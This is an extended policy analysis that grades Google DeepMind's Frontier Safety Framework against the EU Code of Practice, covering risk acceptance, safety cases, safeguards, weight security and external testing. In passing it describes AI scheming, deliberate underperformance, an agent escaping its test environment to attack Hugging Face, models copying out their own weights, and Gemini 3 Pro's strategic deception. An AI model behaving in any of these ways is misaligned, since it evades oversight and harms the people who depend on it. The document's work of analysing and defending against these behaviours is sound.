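The glossary describes acceptable levels of residual risk as "determined by the T/CCLs as relevant". This could mean that a model with safeguards must be no more dangerous than a model below the level would be without them. That standard would be usable, because two teams could argue from evidence about whether a model meets it, but Google does not state it explicitly. Elsewhere, Google's test is whether safeguards have sufficiently reduced "the increase in likelihood of harm" from a deployment, which leaves out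 how severe the harm would be.

Other companies are just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), in which SaferAI scored 12 companies, gave every company less than 25 percent for defining its risk tolerance, partly because they used words such as "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions.

Google has a principled reason for not publishing a threshold for severe harm. An earlier Google DeepMind paper argued that society, not the company, should decide which harms are severe. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) quote this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* and reply that, until society agrees on a definition, Google DeepMind must make clear what scale of harm it means. The Code supports their position because it makes the signatory responsible for setting and justifying the criteria for accepting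 risk. Google already uses some threshold whenever it approves a release, and publishing a provisional one would give regulators and the public something specific to dispute.

### Weaker safeguards on rival models

When Google judges misuse risk, it may consider the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models. If a rival model has reached the same level and has weaker safeguards, Google reasons that releasing its own model is less likely to create much marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what already exists.

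Suppose the yearly chance of a certain attack was 1 in 1,000 before generative AI, and a poorly protected rival model has raised it to 3 in 1,000. If the chance stays at 3 in 1,000 after Google releases a Gemini model, the release has added no marginal risk.

The reasoning is sound in this example, because holding back the Gemini model would prevent no attacks and would deprive legitimate users of a useful tool. The Code also leaves some room for comparison with other models. Measure 3.1 lists market analyses of their capabilities as a source of information, and the acceptance decision must take such information into account.

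But every company can reason the same way. Two companies with equally weak safeguards could each cite the other to justify going ahead, and neither would take responsibility for the extra 2 in 1,000. A comparison can also go out of date. If the rival improves its safeguards, attackers may switch to Gemini, and Google has not committed to reconsidering its decision in that case.

The Code's wording also counts against Google, because signatories must judge the risks "stemming from the model". The Code reduces a signatory's duties for a model that resembles another one only if the other is a safe reference model. Under Google's clause, by contrast, a rival's poor safeguards make it easier for a Gemini model to pass. The Code gives Google no clear basis for accepting an otherwise unacceptable risk on the grounds that another company has already created a similar one, though Google can reasonably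 use rival models as evidence of what attackers would do.

The severity of the conflict depends on how much weight Google gives the comparison, which is only one of several factors it considers. Google does not list the comparison among the factors for deploying models at the ML R&D and misalignment levels.

### Publishing the weights

Google's security test has an exception for cases where "the benefits of the open release of model weights outweigh the risks". Once a model's weights are public, anyone can run it and, as Google acknowledges, may be able to remove its safeguards.

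People often weigh benefits when deciding which risks to accept, as with cars and medicines. Open weights let outside researchers study a model closely and defenders run it on their own systems. Publishing weights is also an external deployment, so under the exception Google would still have to find the remaining misuse risk acceptable. The Code does not forbid open release either, and its security duties end once a model's parameters are public.

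But Google would struggle to show that a model at a misuse CCL passes the deployment test if its case relies on safeguards that users can remove. Its best argument would be that comparable open models already exist. The exception for open weights and the comparison with rivals could therefore together justify a release that neither would justify alone.

Under Measure 4.2, the decision to proceed depends on whether the risk is acceptable, and the measure does not mention benefits. A signatory could try to build benefits into its criteria, but would have to justify how those criteria keep the risk acceptable. Google does not say how large the benefits must be or how it would measure them. Nobody can recall published weights, so two of the remedies in Measure 4.2, withdrawal and recall, would no longer work. This is a reason to require a wider safety margin for an open release.

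### Development and internal use

For the misuse levels, Google applies its deployment test only to external releases. The Code also covers development and use, and it defines use to include the signatory's own.

Google's exemption is easiest to defend for misuse, since most potential attackers are outside the company. Google states that its baseline controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, effectively address misuse by insiders at the current levels. Its researchers also need versions without safeguards to find out what a model can do. In effect, Google has judged the internal risk acceptable and given a reason, but it has made a single judgement for every model at a misuse level. Google has no higher CBRN or cyber levels, so that judgement would also cover a far more capable successor unless Google revised it.

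The exemption for further development is harder to defend for loss of control, because a model can escape during testing, as the OpenAI agent that attacked Hugging Face did. Google defines an internal deployment as a release to its employees for internal use, which does not really describe testing an unfinished model. A similar test at Google would probably count as development, so Google could run it without first deciding that the risk of escape was acceptable. Google promises safeguards throughout a model's life, including during training, but it does not make further development depend on whether they are good enough.

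Google commits to assessing a new model for critical capabilities before its first external deployment, but sets no such deadline for internal deployment. It could therefore use a model internally for high-risk work before finding out whether it has reached a level that requires approval. Google writes that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development, so it may well test earlier.

A company cannot fully assess a model before it is finished, so the Code requires only lighter evaluations during development. Google could meet the development duty with a lighter rule of its own, such as not testing an autonomous model until someone has confirmed that the test environment can contain it.

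### The overall risk

Measure 4.1 of the Code requires companies to judge the overall systemic risk as well as each separate risk. Google judges its capability levels one at a time, and describes its mitigations as those needed to make risk acceptable "relative just to the specific T/CCL".

Several acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a company tolerates a yearly chance of severe harm of up to 1 percent in each domain, and a model poses a 0.9 percent chance in each of four. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one severe harm is:

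1 − (1 − 0.009)⁴ ≈ 3.6%

Risks can also combine. An attacker might use a model that is below both the manipulation and cyber CCLs to persuade someone to reveal a password, then to exploit the access it gives. Barrett and colleagues found that version 3.0's risk categories left out combinations of misuse and misalignment. Version 3.1 covers part of this gap by treating AI research ability as something that can increase misuse, misalignment and structural risks.

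The Code does not prescribe a method for judging overall risk or require a number. A few paragraphs on how the risks interact, and on whether the model is acceptable as a whole, could meet the duty. This would avoid an objection Google could raise to calculating a total, which is that it would be a sum of guesses. Google's domains have no common unit, and the largest risk will often matter far more than the rest.

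Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes "holistic" assessments of ML R&D risks and of loss-of-control risks. Each covers only one area, so neither is an overall judgement of risk. The executive summary is the natural place to look for one.

### The safety margin

The Code's safety margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as later capability gains; errors in the assessment, such as tests that fail to draw out a model's full ability; and safeguards that people circumvent, deactivate or subvert.

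Alert thresholds deal mainly with later capability gains. They can absorb some testing error too, but only if Google makes the gap below the CCL large enough for both. If *C* is the capability at the CCL, *g* the expected gain before the next assessment and *e* the amount by which tests may understate capability, the threshold should be no higher than:

*C* − *g* − *e*

Suppose the CCL is at 100 on some scale, and Google expects a gain of 10 points before the next assessment. A threshold that allows only for this gain would be at 90. A model with a true capability of 95 that scores 88 would not trigger an alert, but a 10-point gain would take it past the CCL. If Google also allowed for 7 points of testing error, the threshold would be at 83 and the model would trigger an alert. Real capabilities do not fit on one scale, but the two allowances still need to be added together.

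Google does not list testing error among the factors for its residual risk assessment. It addresses such error in other ways, including by testing conservatively for misuse and by applying safeguards when it cannot rule out that a model has reached a CCL. The omission matters most for CBRN, where Google called its own estimates of harm "highly uncertain" in the Gemini 3 Pro report.

The same list does include capability improvements after the assessment and the chance of mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", a phrase from the Code. But Google writes that its assessment "could" take these factors into account, while the Code requires the margin to account for them.

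The alert thresholds are also not part of the decision tree. A model that has crossed one but has not reached a CCL or TCL still counts as acceptable under the first rule, though in practice the response plan will usually add safeguards. Once a model reaches the CCL, the alert threshold no longer helps. The safety margin then has to come from safeguards stronger than Google's best estimate of what the model needs, and Version 3.1 does not require them to be stronger.

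### What a safety case must show

Before the governance function approves a deployment, a safety case must show how Google has reduced the severe risks associated with a CCL to an acceptable level.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) illustrates the method for cyber offence. The developer starts with the claim that its model lacks the capabilities to pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer then identifies the ways the model could cause harm, derives test tasks that stand in for them, defines the conditions for each test and links the results to the claim. A reader can then see which evidence supports each step.

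The template describes an inability argument, which works only while a model is too weak to cause the harm. Google requires a safety case only after a model has reached a CCL, and by then the inability argument no longer works for that level. Google must then argue mainly from its safeguards, the scope of the release or the model's tendencies. This is harder because the argument has to account for attackers who have not yet tried to break the safeguards.

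Google DeepMind has published its own inability argument, which Barrett and colleagues reviewed. The company claims that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It argues that a model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of a top human to cause such harm, and that test results indicate Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

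A team of six spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They could not tell whether Google had used the argument to decide on deployment or had meant it only as research. The argument did not define "severe harm", so they used their own definition: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. The argument also covered "internal deployment" without making clear whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees.

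The reviewers also doubted Google DeepMind's first premise, that human employees under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm unless they are exceptionally stealthy. They pointed to the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers, and to a 2012 software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. The CrowdStrike case is the better example, since Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. Both were accidents that involved no stealth. They show that one bad change can cause enormous damage before anyone stops it, but not that a saboteur would escape notice.

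On the second premise, the reviewers found moderate support for the claim that the model performed poorly on Google's tests, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked the relevant abilities in real use. They also found no proof that the model had not deliberately underperformed. The argument did not include the conditions that would invalidate it, even though it depended on the model lacking certain abilities and Google was working to improve some of them. Measure 7.2 of the Code requires a description of the foreseeable conditions under which the case for accepting a risk would no longer hold.

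The reviewers judged the argument by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than Google intended. They praised its clear structure and Google's decision to publish the tests, and attributed the gaps to the state of the field. Their findings still suggest checking whether any safety case from Google defines the harm, describes the deployment precisely and states the conditions under which the case expires.

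### The decision to release Gemini 4 Argon

In October 2026, Kavukcuoglu announced that Google was giving developers, enterprises, scientists and consumers access to Gemini 4 Argon. Google reportedly could not rule out that the model had reached the CBRN and cyber CCLs. If Google treated the model as having reached them, its own rules required a safety case before giving this access.

The structure of Google's safety report suggests that the grounds for release differed by domain. For CBRN and cyber, the case for release depends on safeguards, and Google tested how much harmful use they cover and how well they resist jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. For ML R&D, the case depends on the model lacking the capability, because Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. For loss of control, Google made a broader assessment with stated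 assumptions. A new jailbreak could therefore undermine the case for CBRN and cyber without affecting the case for ML R&D, while a jump in research automation could undermine only the ML R&D case.

The misuse chapters have no section called a safety case. The conclusion of the safeguards chapter comes closest, and a checker should compare it with the definition in version 3.1. The checker should also note whether Google relied on rival models' weaker safeguards, and how much risk it was willing to accept.

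Kovacs reported that vetted cyber defenders had received the model first, without guardrails. The Code lists staged access for vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation, but in this case the first users had fewer restrictions than the public would have later, so the protection came from choosing those users carefully.

This order makes sense because defenders need a model that will find and exploit weaknesses without refusing, and a head start lets them repair some systems before attackers can use the public version. But general access followed within two weeks, which left little time to make repairs or learn from how the first users behaved.

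Because of the early access, Google also had two versions to judge. Tests of the public version's safeguards show little about what would happen if a criminal took over a defender's account. Under the Code, a risk assessment generally covers all the versions that together create the risk, including those with few or no safeguards. Google's decision on the general release should therefore have included the risk from the defenders' version.

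The grades below are for the text of version 3.1.

| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 4.1: Describe the acceptance criteria | Shown |
| 4.1: Justify them | Partial: no threshold for acceptable risk |
| 4.1: Judge each specified risk, apart from CBRN accidents | Stated |
| 4.1: Judge the overall risk | Not shown |
| 4.1: Allow for later capability gains | Partial: alert thresholds for CCLs only |
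| 4.1: Allow for assessment error | Partial: conservative testing, but no explicit margin |
| 4.1: Allow for failing mitigations | Partial: Google "could" consider them |
| 4.2: Release a model only if its risks are acceptable | Stated, with exceptions that the Code may not allow |
| 4.2: Use it internally only if its risks are acceptable | Partial: high-risk uses at some levels, otherwise security only |
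| 4.2: Develop it further only if its risks are acceptable | Partial: security only |
| 4.2: Restrict, withdraw or recall it if necessary | Not shown |

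## Comparing safeguards and the protection of model weights

Commitment 5 of the EU Code of Practice covers safety mitigations, which Google calls deployment mitigations, and Commitment 6 covers security mitigations. Safety depends on security, because someone who steals a model's weights may be able to remove its safeguards.

### The choice of safeguards

For models at a misuse level, Google lists six kinds of safeguard in version 3.1: safety training, monitoring, account moderation, detecting and patching jailbreaks, user verification, and bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws. For models at an ML R&D or misalignment level, it lists limits on what the model can access, monitoring with escalation, auditing, and alignment training. Both lists begin with "may include", so Google commits to developing safeguards for these models but not to using any particular one.

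Measure 5.1 leaves the choice open too. It gives eight examples of safety mitigations, which match Google's framework and the headings of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report unevenly:

| Example in the Code | Version 3.1 | Gemini 4 Argon report |
|---|---|---|
| Filter training data | Not named as a safeguard | Model training section |
| Monitor and filter inputs and outputs | Monitoring, jailbreak detection | Safeguards during use |
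| Train the model to refuse | Safety training | Model training section |
| Stage access to the model | User verification | Trusted access section |
| Give others tools to reduce the risk | Not named | Fairwind, which equips cyber defenders |
| Quantitative safety guarantees | Not named | No section |
| Safe ecosystems of AI agents | Not named | No section |
| Emerging methods, such as transparent reasoning | Reasoning monitoring, as an option at the stealth TCL | AI control section |

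AI control means limiting the harm a model could do even if its aims conflict with its developer's. A signatory does not have to use every example, so the empty cells are not failures to comply. The model training section is the place to look for data filtering, but its heading does not show whether Google did any.

### Robustness under attack

The stricter part of Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", taking into account how the company releases the model. Such pressure includes jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks (further training to undo the model's safety training).

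Google tested both the coverage of Argon's misuse safeguards and their resistance to jailbreaks, and neither test is enough alone. If the safeguards cover a share *c* of harmful requests, and an attacker gets past them on a share *j* of the covered requests, the attacker succeeds on this share overall:

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *j*

With 95 percent coverage and a 10 percent jailbreak rate, an attacker succeeds on 14.5 percent of requests. Testing only coverage would give an estimate of 5 percent, and testing only jailbreaks would give 10 percent.

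Google also assesses how severe a jailbreak is. One that gets a single vague answer matters much less than one that unlocks detailed help with almost any request. A checker grading robustness should use three results from the Argon report: the share of harmful requests the safeguards covered, the effort testers needed to defeat them, and the severity of the worst jailbreak the testers found. Even if Google considered these results good enough, the AI Office could disagree that the safeguards are "sufficiently" robust.

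The headings also suggest a gap, since Google's coverage section is about CBRN as a whole but the matching robustness section is about "Chemical & Biological Harm". Google may have concentrated on these two because radiological and nuclear attacks require materials that are hard to get, which limits how much a model's advice can help. But the Code's specified risk includes all four fields, and a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

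An outside comparison called the AI Security Leaderboard found this kind of unevenness in an earlier Google model. Its testers defeated the safeguards of Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300, while the safeguards of two of the other three models held. Gemini was robust on biology but much weaker on chemical, radiological and nuclear topics, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*. Adam Gleave, whose organisation ran the comparison, said that companies had started with biology partly because their voluntary commitments focused on it.

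Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, replied that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more severe than others. That is a fair objection to measuring danger by the price of a jailbreak, but it does not explain why biology differed from the other fields. The difference suggests that Google knew how to build stronger safeguards but had not yet applied them everywhere. The results are about Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they are a reason to test Argon in the same fields but do not show that Argon has the same weakness.

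Version 3.1 mentions jailbreaks but not fine-tuning attacks. If a provider lets customers fine-tune a model through its own service, a customer could weaken the safety training without stealing the weights. A checker should find out whether Google offers such fine-tuning for Argon and, if so, whether its robustness tests included these attacks.

Account moderation is weakened when suspended users open new accounts. User verification makes this harder but requires people to prove who they are. Gleave prefers a minimum deposit, which makes each new account more expensive without requiring identification. Google could use either, and the Code does not favour one.

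### Deciding on safeguards in advance

Measure 1.1 requires a framework to describe, at a high level, the safety and security mitigations needed once a model reaches each tier. Google writes in version 3.1 that it may decide on specific mitigations only when a model reaches a level, because it cannot always anticipate what will be appropriate beyond the current frontier.

The two positions are partly compatible. A company can commit to filtering dangerous biology requests without choosing the filter years ahead, and attackers' methods will change in the meantime. Google also recommends a security level for each CCL, which is roughly the kind of description the Code calls for.

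Its safety mitigations are less specific. The same six-item list covers CBRN, cyber and manipulation, although these domains need different safeguards. In biology, a company can block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 treated a question about how sake ferments as a biology question and switched him to a lesser model. That is a minor nuisance, but equally broad blocking would ruin a coding assistant, because writing malicious software can closely resemble writing an ordinary operating system driver. A framework could reflect this difference, for example by relying more on filters for biology and more on user verification for cyber.

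The list also does not show which safeguards Google would add when a model moves from the CBRN TCL to the CBRN CCL. The framework requires a safety case at the higher level, but a safety case is an argument about safeguards and is not itself a safeguard.

Planning ahead matters because safeguards need roughly a year of iteration before they are ready for use, Gleave estimates. Google had a model below the cyber CCL, and less than eight months later it reportedly could not rule out that a newer model had reached that level. A company that waited for the second result before choosing its safeguards could have a finished model without adequate safeguards.

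Google's response plans reduce this danger, as do the safeguards it applies before a model reaches any level. But the Code requires the description in the framework itself, where the AI Office can judge the plan before Google needs it. A short list of minimum safeguards for each level would meet the duty. For the CBRN CCL, the list might include filtering requests and testing the filters against jailbreaks in all four fields. Listing these measures would reveal nothing useful to an attacker.

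### RAND's levels and Google's "2+"

For security, Google borrows a scale from RAND's 2024 report on securing AI model weights. RAND defines five levels by the attackers that each should be able to stop:

- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** standard operations by the world's most capable cyber organisations, chiefly those of states.
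- **SL5:** the top-priority operations of those same organisations.

"Security Level 2+" is Google's own addition. It uses SL2 as a baseline and adds measures against insiders and "well-resourced non-state external actors". These may include teams dedicated to insider risk, background checks, exercises that simulate advanced attackers, and round-the-clock incident response. Google recommends these levels:

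| CCL | Recommended level | Google's main reason for not going higher |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | 2+ | The actors whom the model would help most are unlikely to be able to steal it |
| Cyber uplift | 2+ | Automated defence and social adaptation can limit the damage |
| Harmful manipulation | 2+ | Harm develops more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| ML R&D acceleration | 3 | The weights are only part of the system that speeds up research |
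| ML R&D automation | 4 | None given |

Google calls each level in the table the minimum the whole field should apply, and notes that its own security may often exceed that minimum.

A weakness in Google's reasoning for CBRN is that the thief and the eventual attacker can be different people. Google argues that groups with low to medium resources would gain the most from the model but probably could not steal it. However, a skilled criminal group could steal the weights and sell them, or publish them online, where a small group planning an attack could download them. Google itself warns that a leak of these weights could be highly damaging, which is a reason to protect them against the best-equipped likely thief.

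### The attackers a Security Goal must cover

Measure 6.1 of the EU Code requires a signatory to define a Security Goal, which specifies the attackers its security should withstand. These must include non-state external threats, insider threats and any other attackers the signatory expects.

The Code defines a non-state external threat as an operation roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals spending several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure already in place but no access to the target. RAND describes its third category of attacker, OC3, in almost the same terms, and SL3 is the level meant to stop it. Every Security Goal must therefore include an attacker close to the one RAND assigns to SL3, while Google's level for misuse CCLs starts from SL2.

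The extra measures in level 2+ could close this gap. Google aims them at the same two groups that the Code names, and the Code does not specifically require SL3. But Google gives the measures only as examples, so outsiders cannot tell whether they would stop a team of ten with €1 million. Google also justifies its CBRN recommendation by referring to attackers who fall short of OC3, which adds to the doubt. A signatory has to plan for an OC3-like team even if that team is not the most likely user of the model.

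Google writes that models able to greatly assist cyber attacks "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors", but considers the cost of stronger security unwarranted. If Google expects states to try to steal such a model, its Security Goal must include them, whatever the cost of defending against them. Google could still argue about which defences are proportionate.

The Code defines insider threats broadly, to include senior managers, disgruntled employees, industrial spies who have joined the company, AI models that copy their own weights out, and accidental leaks. Google's insider measures deal mainly with people. Google notes that security also protects against a model exfiltrating itself, but acknowledges that RAND did not design its security levels specifically for the ML R&D domain. A model already runs on the company's computers and may have permission to write and execute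 code there, so defences against outside intruders may not stop it.

The goal also covers more models than Google's levels do. It applies to every model with systemic risk, apart from those covered by the exemption described below, while Google recommends a level only once a model reaches a CCL. For models below that point, Google refers to its Secure AI Framework, a general approach to securing AI systems, and its common security infrastructure, but doesn't specify which attackers these should withstand. The Code lets signatories introduce defences in stages as models become more capable, which supports Google's use of levels, but the lowest stage still needs a goal.

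### The measures in Appendix 4

Appendix 4 lists 25 concrete measures in five groups and gives an objective for each measure. The table shows which measures Google names in version 3.1.

| Group | Named by Google | Not named |
|---|---|---|
| **4.1 General security** (4 measures) | Identity and access management | Email filtering, rules for portable storage, software updates |
| **4.2 Unreleased weights** (6) | Nothing specific | A register of all copies, alerts for copying, encryption, decryption only in temporary memory, confidential computing, restricted physical access |
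| **4.3 Access through interfaces** (4) | Hardening in general | Access checks every six months, reviews of interface software, limits on output, fewer people with direct access |
| **4.4 Insider threats** (4) | Background checks, checking training data for tampering | Staff training, sandboxes around models |
| **4.5 Assurance** (7) | Red-teaming, incident response | Outside security reviews, bug bounties for security, staff integrity tests, a reporting channel, intrusion detection tools |

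Google clearly names five of the 25 items on the Code's list and comes close to naming some others. It mentions sandboxes (isolated computing environments) for handling untrusted inputs, while the Code calls for them around the model to stop it escaping. Google lists bug bounties as a defence against misuse, not as a test of its network. At levels 3 and 4, it adds measures to prevent data theft, isolate the weights and strengthen data centres, which overlap with group 4.2. The Code's list, however, applies to covered models well before they can automate AI research.

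In one place, Google calls for "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is almost exactly the Code's title for group 4.3. Google may have had the Code in mind, but the phrase alone does not show that Google has adopted the four measures under that title.

Given the scale of its data centres, Google very likely already takes most of the measures that appear as gaps in the table, such as encrypting its weights and keeping its software up to date. The Code requires only a high-level description of these measures in the framework, with the full account in the Model Report. But the mitigations chapter of Google's Argon report has no section on protecting the weights, even though the chapter's title includes the word "security". Any evidence that Argon has level 2+ protection would have to be elsewhere in the report.

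### Goals without benchmarks

RAND's report contains both security goals, which describe the attackers to stop, and benchmarks, which are concrete measures for stopping them. Google adopts only the goals. To justify this, it quotes RAND's warning that the benchmarks are "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". Security also changes quickly, so a fixed list can force a company to keep an old measure after a better one becomes available.

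The Code lets a signatory depart from a listed measure if it uses an alternative that achieves the same objective. For example, the Code calls for storing encryption keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip built to keep them safe. Google could instead store the keys on a chip of its own design, provided that chip prevented unauthorised access to the weights equally well and Google justified the substitution in its Model Report.

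A statement that security is "generally aligned" with RAND's SL2 cannot provide this justification, because it describes an overall level, while the Code requires each objective to be addressed separately. A company could defend very well against outside hackers but keep no register of where its weights are stored, and an overall level would not show this gap. Two companies could also claim level 2+ with quite different protections. Google can keep its levels, but to meet Measure 6.2 it also needs a list matching its own measures to the 25 objectives. It could give that list to the AI Office without publishing it.

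### Security that depends on rivals

Google believes its security levels will be "of limited social utility" unless every frontier developer adopts them. It stresses that the whole field must adopt level 4 for the automation CCL.

The proviso is partly right. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief needs only one of them. With a yearly theft risk of *pᵢ* at company *i*, and assuming the risks are independent, the chance that at least one model is stolen is:

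1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*)

Suppose there are five such companies, each with a 10 percent risk of theft. The chance of at least one theft is about 41 percent. If Google alone cuts its risk to 1 percent, that chance falls to about 35 percent. If all five do so, it falls to about 5 percent. Joint action reduces the risk far more, but Google's effort still helps if no other company joins in. It helps more if Google's model is better than the others, because the thief then has no equal substitute.

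Google goes further than this argument supports. It may lower a recommended security level if its model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of other publicly available models with weaker security. It can also judge its existing security adequate because that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Every company could pass that test with inadequate security, as with the comparison of rivals' safeguards.

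The European Union's Code has a narrower exemption. Commitment 6 does not apply to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. If a rival offers its model only through an online service and protects it poorly, Google could cite that weak security as a reason to lower its own. The Code would not exempt Google's model, however, because a thief would still have to steal the rival's.

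The exemption also requires the downloadable model to be stronger, whereas Google's proviso applies to models that are similar. The Code does not explain how to compare two models with different strengths. Suppose a Gemini model is weaker than an open model overall but better at virology. Stealing it would still give an attacker more help with virology than the open model could, so the Code's purpose suggests that the exemption should not apply.

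Older Gemini models could become exempt as open models overtake them. Models that remain covered will need protection even after Google retires them, because the duty lasts until a company publishes or securely deletes the weights.

| Requirement | Grade |
|---|---|
| 5.1: Apply safety mitigations throughout the model's life | Stated, and shown for Gemini 4 Argon |
| 5.1: Make them robust under attack | Partial: no robustness section for radiological or nuclear harm |
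| 1.1: Describe the safety mitigations each tier needs | Partial: a list of options |
| 1.1: Describe the security mitigations each tier needs | Partial: a level for each CCL, none for TCLs |
| 6.1: Define a Security Goal | Partial: attackers named only for level 2+ |
| 6.2: Apply the Appendix 4 measures or equivalents | Partial: five of 25 clearly named |
| 6: Protect every model the Code does not exempt | Partial: Google may lower security to match rivals |

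## Comparing the duties on external assessment

Google sets its own capability levels, tests its own models against them and decides for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the European Union's Code, independent evaluators must test a model before release, others must be able to study it afterwards, and in some cases outside reviewers must check the security around its weights.

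### What the Code requires

Under Appendix 3.5, outside evaluators must test the model for each systemic risk before release, in addition to the signatory's own tests and to the same standards of rigour. They need expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and sound information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see. The signatory must give them adequate access, information and time. The Code's guide for testing time is 20 business days for most risks, the same as for internal teams. The signatory may not store or analyse the evaluators' prompts or the model's answers without the evaluators' express permission.

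The Code allows one exception besides the exemption for similarly safe or safer models, which applies both before and after release. A signatory can go ahead without outside evaluators if it searched early and still could not appoint anyone qualified, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether to accept the risk. The Code's example of a proper search is a public call open for 20 business days. The call and another 20 business days of testing would take eight weeks, so a company that may need outside evaluators should start looking at least two months before launch.

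Measure 3.5 applies after release. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to three things:

- the most capable version on the market for the risk in question
- that version's chains of thought, meaning its written reasoning
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, such as a "helpful-only" model that answers requests without refusing

The signatory must also publish its criteria for judging applications from evaluators. It may not train its models on their tests without permission, or retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing what they find. Retaliation would include suing an evaluator or blocking their account.

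Evaluators lose this protection if they deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published disclosure procedure, which lets the company delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the risk.

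A company could do well on Appendix 3.5 and still fail Measure 3.5. Appendix 3.5 covers assessment before release, when the company can choose the evaluators and use their results in its own release decision. Measure 3.5 covers assessment after release, when researchers the company did not seek out can apply, pursue their own questions and publish the answers.

The duty on security is weaker because Appendix 4.5 calls for regular independent security reviews only if the company's internal expertise is inadequate. Google has large security teams and could reasonably argue that its expertise is adequate. But the company makes that judgment itself, and its teams may not know about gaps in their own expertise.

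Google writes in version 3.1 that its security infrastructure undergoes penetration testing (simulated attacks), but does not say whether outsiders carry it out. The Gemini 3 Pro report also lists a bug bounty among Google's security measures. The bounty attracts outside scrutiny but does not replace a systematic review of how Google protects its weights.

### Who counts as independent

The Code defines "independent external" as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. The evaluator must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, and contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies must protect that freedom.

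An evaluator can be paid and still be independent, since otherwise no commercial testing firm could qualify. The share of its income that comes from the fee matters, although the Code gives no cut-off. A firm that earns 60 percent of its income from Google may worry that delivering bad news will lose it the contract, while a firm that earns 5 percent could absorb the loss.

Panoplia Laboratories' trial with laboratory novices is a harder case, because it was coordinated and partly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped found. Panoplia may still have been completely free to draw its own conclusions, but anyone checking would need to see the funding terms before counting the trial as independent.

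The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is easier to classify because it does not depend on Google for money, though like any evaluator it needs Google to give it access to unreleased models.

### "Where required or appropriate"

Google qualifies every mention of outsiders in version 3.1. It involves external parties "where required or appropriate" and external experts "as needed", and reviews external evaluations "as appropriate". The Code requires outside testing unless an exception applies, while most of Google's wording makes it depend on whether Google sees a need.

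"Where required" is the most useful of these phrases because Google could argue that it already commits the company to any outside testing the Code requires. But a reader would have to know the Code to learn what Google had promised, whereas Measure 1.1 requires the framework itself to describe the company's assessment process at a high level.

The frontierrisk reviewer objects that Google does not explain when or how outside experts would take part, what role they would play or what information they would get. The reviewer contrasts this with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its Risk Reports under certain conditions.

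The criticism is fair, though Google has some reason not to name evaluators or methods years in advance, because both will change. It could still promise that outsiders will test each new frontier model in all four risk domains before release. It arranged outside tests in all four domains for Gemini 3 Pro, so the promise would mainly commit it to doing the same for later models.

Measure 1.1 also requires a framework to describe whether, and by what process, input from outside actors, including governments, influences the decision to go ahead with a model. This input is separate from the results of independent evaluations. Google could meet the duty by writing that outside actors have no influence on the decision. Its statement that it "may engage" them leaves open whether they have any influence and how they would exercise it.

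### Outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro

Google's practice is better than its wording. In November 2025, Google reported outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro that touched on all four of the Code's specified risks:

| Risk | What the testers did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | Red-teamed attack scenarios | Saved time for technically trained users; gave others little help and sometimes hindered them |
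| Radiological and nuclear | Ran a series of evaluations | Moderate potential for misuse, but answers too incomplete to help significantly |
| Cyber offence | Set tasks based on realistic operations | Faster than people at some tasks, such as basic reverse engineering; weaker on hard tasks |
| Harmful manipulation | Sent about 75,000 prompts on topics such as extremism | Few overtly harmful responses |
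| Loss of control: sabotage | Tested its ability to sabotage AI research | Better than earlier Gemini models, but inconsistent at complex sabotage |
| Loss of control: deception | Created situations in which deception would pay | A substantial tendency to deceive strategically in limited circumstances |

The external testers used their own methods, and Google says their findings informed its decision on whether the model had reached a CCL. Their work on loss of control added the most because it went beyond Google's main tests, which measured how well the model could do AI research and evade oversight. The testers also examined whether the model could sabotage research and whether it tended to deceive people.

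The manipulation test was a poor match for the Code because it counted harmful responses, whereas the risk the Code specifies is the distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour. A model could avoid openly extremist language and still be very persuasive. Google's own study measured persuasion, but Google reports no outside test of persuasion.

Google describes the outside results as consistent with its own in several domains, and concluded that the outside evaluations "confirmed the effectiveness of the current approach". Agreement between separate tests is reassuring, but it carries more weight when readers can examine both. Google published only its own summaries of the outside work, not the testers' reports. It also does not explain what it would do if outside testers found a model more dangerous than its own staff did.

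### Names, access and time

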